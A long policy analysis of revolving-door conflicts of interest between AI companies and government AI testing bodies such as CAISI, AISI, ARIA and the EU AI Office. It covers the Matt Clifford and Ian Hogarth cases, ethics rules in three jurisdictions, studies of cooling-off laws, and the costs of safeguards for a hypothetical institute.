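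By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the White House was taking more control of it. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, around the time Burns left, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

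The centre had also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Some critics now fear that the administration could alter or tone down findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. A White House official told The Information that the move was planned because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

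Keeping a former Anthropic researcher out of the director's office did not settle whether the centre was independent, because a director with no industry background can still depend on a White House that wants a particular answer. The lack of publications also makes suspicion harder to answer, because outsiders who can't read the centre's findings have to judge it by its staff's careers and by whom they report to. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

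Other governments may care more about White House control than about where staff used to work. Britain had reason to after September, when AISI lost its early access to American models because of White House restrictions. Among developers, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that it finds the centre useful but not necessarily impartial, since a company might want a friendly tester as much as a fair one.

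### Matt Clifford and ARIA

The British case concerns the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which uses public money to fund high-risk science. ARIA doesn't test AI models or oversee developers, but its founding chair, Matt Clifford, helped set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI, and had been the prime minister's AI adviser.

On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced Clifford's appointment as managing director of international affairs, responsible for its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA. ARIA was a customer of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, and also held licences with other AI providers. Clifford would therefore have chaired a public body while representing one of its suppliers.

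The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), said officials had known about the plan since 31 July. They assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use information from ARIA to help the company.

ARIA defended the arrangement by pointing to this formal review. Anthropic said that Clifford was not involved in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them. ARIA's executives handled those discussions separately, with outside lawyers. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

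The defence addresses the worry that Clifford would steer a contract to his employer, but not all of the MPs' concerns. On 4 September the committee chair, Chi Onwurah, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister published by the House of Commons. She asked how officials had assessed the conflict and how they would prevent commercially valuable information from leaking, even by accident. Recusal could not remove what Clifford already knew. That also mattered to Anthropic's rivals, because some of them may have shared their prices or plans with ARIA.

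Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, five days after the appointment became public. He said he didn't want the new job to become a distraction from ARIA's work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Both accounts could be true, since the distraction was presumably the MPs' criticism.

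Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that scrutinises ARIA's parent department, sent the business secretary six questions the same day, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked:

- when Clifford had told the business secretary about the job;
- what the agreed arrangement was;
- how officials had assessed the conflict and by what criteria;
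- whether they had considered how it would look to Parliament and the public;
- whether the government would publish the assessment, advice and safeguards;
- whether it would review its rules on moves between senior policy roles and large technology companies.

Byrne also complained that the department had not told his committee directly about the resignation. Onwurah and Byrne both belong to the governing Labour Party, so party rivalry does not explain their objections.

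McDonald told Onwurah on 18 September that he had agreed Clifford would stay until 6 November, under a longer list of safeguards, while the department looked for a successor. Clifford now had to stay out of any discussion that could shape the wider AI sector to Anthropic's particular benefit. He also had to avoid even appearing to use his position to help the company's fundraising or public profile. ARIA could agree no partnerships with Anthropic during this period and had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards.

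The ban on partnerships is the firmest of these because it applies to ARIA itself and doesn't rely on Clifford to notice a conflict. The rule about appearances is much harder to comply with. His job at Anthropic involved meeting foreign governments, and their officials might reasonably have wondered whether the chair of a British public agency was speaking only for the company.

In his reply, McDonald gave the date when officials learned of the job and described the safeguards, but he did not include the assessment or explain the criteria behind it. He also did not answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to resolve. He told officials to consider how his department could manage conflicts better, but Byrne wanted a broader review that would also cover the rules on moving to technology companies.

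The department spent about a month on safeguards that lasted less than a week after the job became public. Publishing them on 2 September might have helped, because MPs could have debated specific safeguards instead of guessing what officials had agreed. But it might not have saved the arrangement, because Onwurah objected to the combination of jobs itself. The case shows that legislators can lose confidence in how a government handles conflicts of interest without any evidence of a biased decision. It provides much less evidence about AISI's test results, which Clifford's role at ARIA gave him no power to change.

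### Measuring the public's trust

Onwurah, Byrne and McDonald all mentioned public confidence or appearances, but none of them cited any measure of public opinion in their letters. Committee chairs follow such appointments closely, but many voters may never have heard of ARIA or CAISI, so MPs' anger is a poor guide to the size of any public reaction.

A survey experiment could measure how these moves affect trust by giving people the same story with one detail changed. For example, everyone might read that a government institute had tested a new AI model and found no serious danger. Half, chosen at random, would also read that the lead tester used to work for the company that built it. Because of the random assignment, a difference in trust between the groups would come from that detail.

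The experiment should also include a version in which the institute finds a serious danger. If people reason like the minister in the earlier example, the tester's old job should reduce their trust in the reassuring result much more than in the alarming one. If it reduces trust in both equally, they may simply dislike the company or people who change sides. Other versions could describe a tester who came from a rival developer or one who is about to join the company.

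Such a study needs a large sample. If about half of respondents trust the result, researchers comparing two groups of 1,000 people could reliably detect a difference of about 6 percentage points. To learn whether the old job matters more for reassuring findings, they would need four groups. With 1,000 people in each, they could reliably detect a difference between the two effects only if it was about 9 points or more.

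Even a clear survey result would measure trust after publicity, not the usual level of trust, because respondents would learn about the tester's career, which people outside the survey would rarely know. An opinion poll only on whether government, companies or independent experts should test AI would not answer the question either. Someone who chooses "independent experts" may picture a professor or may be happy with a former Anthropic engineer, and the poll would need a question about staff backgrounds to distinguish the two.

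### Do lists of hires show influence?

Campaigners tend to see these moves as part of a pattern, while defenders see them as individual careers. Writing for the Revolving Door Project, Aya Dardari (2026) argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that hiring officials helps the industry get weak regulation and lucrative contracts. The group's list of 98 former officials shows that companies have had many opportunities to gain influence this way, but it can't show how often they succeeded.

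Anthropic's record in Washington does not fit neatly with the theory that hiring former officials wins a company better treatment. The company employs Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, and has a former Trump White House official on its board, yet it faced export restrictions in June and a long dispute with the Pentagon. The restrictions might have lasted longer without those connections. And if companies in trouble hire more former officials, as banks may do, the firms with the most hires could have the worst relations with government even if those hires helped.

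The Biden officials on the list pose a further difficulty, because many of them probably have few friends in the Trump administration. They could still help a company in Congress or under a later president, or through their knowledge of how agencies work. To show influence, researchers would need to pick a particular decision and establish what officials intended before the hire, whom the new employee contacted and what changed afterwards. They would also need to compare it with similar decisions in which the company had no such employee.

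According to The Next Web, Tom Brake, who runs the British campaign group Unlock Democracy, told The Guardian that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. For example, a former adviser may know which demands ministers would drop under pressure. This harm does not depend on contacts or favours, and it would be hard to find in records of officials' decisions, since the officials might do nothing unusual. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, argued more broadly that rebuilding trust requires a clear line between the interests of technology companies and those of citizens.

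A very clear line between developers and oversight bodies would exclude some of the people governments most need. Clifford had spent years on public work, including building the team that became AISI, before he joined Anthropic. Burns was willing to leave industry for a much smaller public body and lost the post within days. Other researchers considering such a move have probably noticed, and may reasonably conclude that no safeguard they accept would protect them if the White House turned against their old employer. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in these roles, but few candidates may look nonpartisan if both parties have strong opinions about their old employers.

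## Which rules limit conflicts of interest, and what do they cost?

Governments mostly use six tools to limit conflicts of interest: disclosure, divestment, recusal, duties of confidentiality, cooling-off periods and higher pay. No single tool covers every way an employer could affect an official's judgement, and most of the six make public work less attractive to the people an AI institute wants to hire.

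### What each tool blocks

| Tool | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden interests | The interests themselves, and assumptions nobody thinks to declare |
| Divestment | A retained financial stake | Hope of a job, shared assumptions and confidential knowledge |
| Recusal | The effect of any known tie on decisions about that company | Ties nobody knows about, and decisions that affect the company indirectly |
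| Confidentiality duty | Deliberate sharing of secrets | Whatever a person remembers and uses without noticing |
| Cooling-off period | The value of a job earned by leniency, and the freshness of secrets | Shares and shared assumptions |
| Higher pay | Part of the pay gap with industry | Everything else |

Disclosing an interest does not remove it, so disclosure does little unless someone acts on it. For example, if a register shows that an evaluator owns Anthropic shares, a manager can give the Anthropic tests to someone else.

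Recusal is more flexible, because it can cover conflicts arising from an old job, a shareholding or a current job application. But someone else must be able to do the work, and that person may be hard to find during an incident. Recusal also can't remove what a person already knows, as in Matt Clifford's case.

A duty of confidentiality forbids a former tester from handing a private test to a developer, but breaches are hard to detect. A cooling-off period gives the institute time to replace the test. It also delays any reward for leniency, but most of the reward remains. An official who expected to spend the next four years at a developer would still spend three and a half there after a six-month wait, keeping about seven-eighths of the reward. Japan's no-return rule is stricter because it has no end date, but it applies to ministries, not companies.

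Higher pay would have a similarly modest effect on the career incentive. Raising AISI's maximum salary from £145,000 to £200,000 would cut the gap with an assumed industry salary of £600,000 by only 12 per cent, and would cost up to £5.5 million a year for 100 staff. The better argument for higher pay is that it would help the institute recruit and keep people.

### Ian Hogarth's agreement

In June 2023, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the body that grew into AISI. He agreed terms with the top official of the science department (DSIT), which hosted the body at the time. DSIT published a summary in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*.

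Four of his investments, in Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera, fell directly within the new body's scope. He gave up his shares in all but Stability AI, where he kept them but arranged to make no personal gain. He also gave up his stake in Faculty, although officials had judged that company out of scope. That looks prudent now that Faculty is Anthropic's partner for embedded evaluation. Officials therefore need to review such agreements when the work of an institute or a company changes.

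Hogarth sold the shares at their June 2023 value, whatever they were worth on the day of the sale. Shares in a private company can take months to sell, and he would otherwise have profited from any rise in the meantime, including one that his own institute's findings helped cause. The fixed price ended his financial interest in Anthropic's success on the day he started.

Hogarth's choice may also have cost him a lot of money. He called it "expensive" but right. The Star reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. At those valuations, a hypothetical £100,000 stake would have grown to £22.5 million, or somewhat less if the company had issued new shares to other investors.

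He kept a good deal. He remained a general partner at the investment firm Plural, chair of the company Phasecraft and a director of several other companies. He also kept investments that officials considered unrelated to AISI's work. In return, he accepted these limits:

- He would stay out of AISI's purchasing decisions where he had a financial interest in the company.
- He would not share non-public information from his role with outside interests.
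- At Plural, he would take no part in decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope.
- He would give up any direct economic interest in those companies, except as a minority passive investor in a collective fund.

The agreement covers his shares in AI developers thoroughly, but his other ties less so. An active investor who chairs an AI institute could learn where the technology is heading and use that knowledge to judge companies outside the institute's scope, without disclosing anything confidential. The published terms also don't restrict what job he takes next. Outsiders can see which companies he left, but the register doesn't show how large his stakes were, who bought them or when.

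### The British rules on leaving government

*Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* sets out three concerns about officials who move to outside jobs. The first is that the hope of a job might influence their work, which is essentially the favour hypothesis. The others are that they might exploit their contacts or sensitive information, and that their new employer might gain an improper advantage from what the officials know about policy or competitors.

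The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) used to advise former ministers and the most senior officials on taking jobs outside government. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that Eric Pickles, a former ACOBA chair, told MPs the committee was "next to useless". When it closed on 13 October 2025, the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over its work on ministers, and the Civil Service Commission its work on senior officials. Departments still handle the vast majority of cases (Civil Service Commission, *Advising on exits*, 2025).

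In April 2026, the commission began its first audits of those decisions, covering 20 departments (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*). It also started a review of the rules for the most senior staff, due to finish that autumn. Enforcement is a weakness. In July, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a public standards watchdog, said the Cabinet Office should explore sanctions for breaches (Civil Service World, 2026, *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*).

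One of ACOBA's last cases was Rishi Sunak's part-time post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for decisions he had made as prime minister. Sunak had made no decisions specific to Anthropic and had met its chief executive at one roundtable with other business leaders. He had also been out of office for 14 months, so some of his knowledge was out of date. He said he would donate his pay to a charity that he and his wife had set up.

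ACOBA still saw a risk that Anthropic would seem to be buying access to government. It advised that, until two years after he left office, Sunak should:

- not lobby the British government for Anthropic, or start any contact with it on the company's behalf;
- not advise on bids or contracts relating to the government's work;
- advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister.

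Sunak left office in July 2024, so these conditions expired in July 2026, only about nine months after the appointment became public, but the ban on using privileged information has no end date. Anthropic confirmed in writing that it would comply and that other staff would handle its dealings with the government.

The rules also cover ordinary AISI evaluators, who are civil servants. Staff below the senior civil service are normally covered for one year after they leave, and they need permission only if at least one of seven triggers applies. One trigger is any official dealings with the new employer in the previous two years. Another is access to commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors. An evaluator who had tested Anthropic's unreleased models would probably need permission to join Anthropic under the first trigger, or OpenAI under the second.

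The evaluator's department then decides, and can impose a waiting period or other conditions. For AISI staff, that department is presumably now the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office is also responsible for the rules, according to *Business Appointment Rules for Crown servants guidance*. Departments only have to publish summaries of decisions about senior staff, so a mid-level evaluator could get permission to move from AISI to a developer without any public record of the decision. This is one reason outsiders can't calculate how often such moves happen.

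The summaries DSIT published for 2025 show how light the restrictions can be. Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, joined Anthropic's policy team 18 days after leaving the department. She could not engage with the British government for three months or lobby for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular for a year, but she could work on the company's memorandum of understanding with the government. James Lowe, the head of AI engineering, left on 1 December and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. He had to stay out of relevant commercial discussions before he left and could not use privileged information afterwards, but his published conditions include no waiting period or lobbying ban.

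The list does not show that either of them worked at AISI, and neither case suggests misconduct. But the department restricted a policy official's contacts more tightly than an engineer's next job. An evaluator's most sensitive knowledge is technical, and a lobbying ban does not protect it.

### The American rules

American law has regulated the revolving door since at least the late 1800s, and today's rules for former officials mainly restrict attempts to influence their old colleagues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. Three criminal statutes matter most for CAISI.

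18 U.S.C. 208 bars current federal employees from taking a personal and substantial part in a particular matter that would affect their own financial interests. The ban also covers matters that would affect the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, an organisation the employee serves as a director, or a company with which the employee is negotiating a job. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* describes recusal during job negotiations as one way federal ethics law tries to regulate the pull of private employment. A CAISI tester who starts job talks with OpenAI therefore has to stop working on matters that affect its finances. The statute does not cover a tester's hope of working there before talks start.

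Paul Christiano is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, so if he serves CAISI as any kind of federal employee, the statute would require at least part of the recusal he has promised. His broader promise to avoid all model evaluations also makes sense, because a bad result for a rival could help OpenAI.

An official can waive the rule if an employee's financial interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect their work. In 2025, the White House gave David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, waivers that let him lawfully work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while keeping some related investments. Regular federal employees who have to sell investments can apply to postpone the capital gains tax, which makes divestment somewhat less costly.

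Sacks was a special government employee, a category for people who expect to work for the government no more than 130 days in any 365. The rule on financial interests covers these employees too, but 18 U.S.C. 209, the ban on outside pay that complicated the Tech Force, does not. A developer could therefore lawfully keep paying someone who advised CAISI part-time, but not someone who joined it full-time. The part-time adviser would still have to stay out of matters affecting that developer. Ethics regulations also generally keep new officials out of matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency authorises them to take part.

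The third statute, 18 U.S.C. 207, applies after people leave government. It permanently bars former officials from representing someone else before the government on a specific matter they personally handled. For a year, former senior officials also may not contact their old agency on behalf of others to seek official action. This one-year ban depends on basic pay and leaves former officials free to advise colleagues behind the scenes (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, *Closing the Revolving Door*, 2023). In 2021 the threshold was $172,400, excluding bonuses and locality pay. Most mid-level testers at CAISI probably fall below it. They could join a developer immediately and help it prepare for CAISI's next test, as long as they did not breach their duties of confidentiality.

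### The European rules

The EU AI Office can be stricter about a person's next job. Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations requires officials to tell their institution about any new occupation they plan to take on within two years of leaving. If the work relates to what they did in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. If it doesn't decide within 30 working days, the person may go ahead. Senior officials also normally face a 12-month ban on lobbying former colleagues about matters they were responsible for. Similar rules cover temporary and contract staff, including many of the office's technical specialists.

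The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the AI Office and can alert it to serious risks from general-purpose models. Panel members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone in this work, and their declarations of interests are public. Outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must meet the same test of independence. The test excludes a developer's current employees but does not automatically exclude former ones.

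| A mid-level evaluator at | Who owns a developer's shares | Who is in job talks with a developer | Who wants to start there |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Must declare relevant shares and follow instructions on keeping or selling them | The department can move them off related work | Needs permission if a trigger applies; a wait is possible |
| CAISI | Must recuse, sell or obtain a waiver, unless an exemption applies | Must recuse | Usually no wait, but a permanent ban on representing others in specific matters they handled |
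| EU AI Office | Must report a conflict; the office can reassign the work | The same | Must give notice; the Commission can forbid related work |

On paper, all three bodies have more control over an evaluator's shareholdings than over their career ambitions. The British and European rules give managers wide discretion over whether staff can take new jobs, so the rules' strength depends on how often managers refuse or delay a move.

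### What cooling-off laws have changed

In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, Law and Long (2012) studied American states that adopted laws on officials' later jobs at different times between 1960 and 1996. The laws covered many public employees, including the commissioners who set electricity prices. If commissioners had been favoring utilities in the hope of a job there, prices should have fallen after a state adopted such a law, relative to states that had not.

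On average, prices did not fall after the laws. When Law and Long looked at each year separately, industrial customers paid about 5 to 9 per cent less in the first four years, but not after that. Prices for households and commercial customers did not change significantly. The estimate of the temporary fall may be too high, because the same analysis also put industrial prices 3 to 4 per cent lower in the five years before the laws, though those earlier differences were not statistically significant. Law and Long suggest that utilities eventually had to pass rising costs on to customers, or that they found other ways to influence commissioners.

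Revolving door laws may have affected who served as state utility commissioners and for how long. Law and Long traced 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those barred by law from later working on their old cases served about three years less, where the average for the whole group was 6.6 years. They were also much less likely to take a private-sector job. The sample is small, and Law and Long advise caution. In a related article, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011), they also found less expertise among commissioners in states with these laws. An AI institute would gain little from a rule that kept its evaluators away from developers but drove out those who understood the models.

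Similarly, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) found in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* that fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures after states restricted lobbying by former legislators. Politicians differ from evaluators in many ways, but both may have well-paid alternatives.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined behaviour in office more directly. Using records of 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021, they found 33 agencies where unusually many people's pay stopped just below the threshold for the one-year ban. They estimate that 49 per cent of staff in those agencies responded to the ban by accepting about $6,400 less in pay. These people had earlier earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues, but accepted fewer promotions as they approached the threshold. They were also more likely to leave the government and, if they left, to become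 lobbyists.

The SEC is a useful check because its staff were exempt from the ban until 2013, and their pay bunched below the threshold only after the exemption ended. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found much the same among congressional staff after a 2007 law barred those paid above a threshold from contacting their former employers for one year.

After the ban took effect at the SEC, lawyers above the pay threshold initiated more enforcement actions relative to colleagues below it. This suggests that their outside prospects had been making them more lenient. The result seems to conflict with deHaan and colleagues' finding that departing SEC lawyers were no more lenient than others. But they studied only cases the SEC had brought, whereas a count of enforcement actions might reflect cases that lawyers would otherwise have dropped. More actions do not necessarily mean better ones, however,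 and lawyers just above and below the threshold may differ in seniority and in the work they do.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also compared agencies where pay bunched below the threshold with agencies where it did not. The agencies with bunching issued fewer rules and imposed less paperwork, which fits the favour hypothesis. This evidence is weaker, because agencies differ in many ways besides their staff's job prospects.

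Using a model based on these results, the study estimated what would happen if the ban changed:

| Change to the one-year ban | Leniency | Supply of people willing to work in government |
|---|---|---|
| Extend it to two years | Down 0.5 per cent | Down 0.13 per cent |
| Abolish it | Up 1.7 per cent | Up 0.2 per cent |

These effects are small partly because staff can avoid the ban by staying below the threshold. The estimates vary between versions of the analysis. Drexel LeBow's summary, *Closing the Revolving Door*, estimates that abolishing the restrictions would increase leniency by almost 3 per cent and recruitment by 0.07 per cent.

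These estimates may understate how many applicants a ban would put off at an AI institute, because they cover a large federal workforce and a ban on contacting a former agency. Evaluators would give up far more if they were banned from working for a developer at all, since many of them could get such a job.

### Three packages for a 100-person institute

A hypothetical institute has 100 staff, ten of whom leave each year. Its managers could require only disclosure and recusal, add compulsory divestment, or add both divestment and a paid six-month cooling-off period.

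| Package | Direct yearly cost | What it adds | Applicants most likely to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and recusal | Staff time for declarations and reassigning work | Keeps known ties out of decisions about the companies concerned | Few |
| Those plus divestment | Little more | Ends financial stakes in developers | Developers' staff with valuable or unvested shares |
| Those plus paid cooling-off | Up to £725,000 | Delays rewards for leniency and lets secrets go out of date | People who expect to return to industry soon |

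Recusing staff from tests of their former employer's models does little to reduce an oversight body's capacity if expertise is widely shared. Suppose the body has 100 staff, 20 of whom recently came from five developers, four from each. With recusal, 96 would still be available for each company's tests. The loss becomes serious only if the four recused staff know that company's systems best. Recusal does not cover an evaluator who hopes to join a developer but has not yet applied.

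Divestment adds almost nothing to the institute's budget because the recruit bears the cost. A person who sells £1 million in shares that later double in value misses out on £1 million, nearly seven years' pay at AISI's maximum. The institute could use Hogarth's terms and fix the price on the day a person starts, but many junior recruits could not easily sell private shares. A blind arrangement, in which somebody else manages the shares, would help little because the evaluator would still know which company they had invested in.

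The third package gives each of ten leavers, on salaries of £145,000, six months' pay. That costs £72,500 per person and £725,000 in total, which is about 1.1 per cent of AISI's £66 million budget but equal to nearly 10 per cent of CAISI's. If the institute paid only the leavers who were joining developers, and there were four of them, the total would fall to £290,000. British rules already allow such payments case by case, but departments should first look for other work the person could do during the wait.

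Leavers would lose much more than the institute spent. Each would earn £227,500 less during six months on civil service pay than in an industry job at the assumed salary of £600,000 a year. A developer might cover some of that loss with a signing bonus, but the promise of one would give staff another reason to please the developer.

Suppose an oversight institute has ten vacancies a year and 40 good applicants, eight of them from developers. If a divestment rule deters half of those eight, 36 applicants remain, including four from developers. If a cooling-off period deters a quarter of those 36, the institute has 27 applicants, including three from developers. It can still fill all ten posts, but it has lost five of the eight applicants with recent inside knowledge. These rates are guesses, and an institute could estimate the real ones by asking people why they turned down its offers.

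The £725,000 would also pay for five more evaluators at the maximum salary. They could repeat important tests and check colleagues' severity ratings. Unlike a waiting period, these checks would make it harder for anyone to slant a finding for any reason, including cultural capture. Kalmenovitz and colleagues similarly suggest that stronger internal governance may achieve more than longer restrictions.

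Divestment seems worth its cost for anyone who judges a developer's models, because recusal works poorly when a finding about one company also affects its few rivals. Requiring everyone to take a paid wait before starting a new job is harder to justify. It makes most sense for evaluators who have seen private tests or several developers' unreleased models. The institute could bar other staff from their new employer's work on government evaluations for six months and let them start other work immediately. The British rules allow such a restriction, but the institute would have to rely largely on the developer to enforce it.

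The institute should base the waiting period on access to sensitive material rather than pay, since federal staff avoided a pay threshold by turning down promotions. Evaluators might then try to avoid sensitive work so they could change jobs without waiting. Managers would have to assign that work themselves and tell applicants about the wait before they accept the job.
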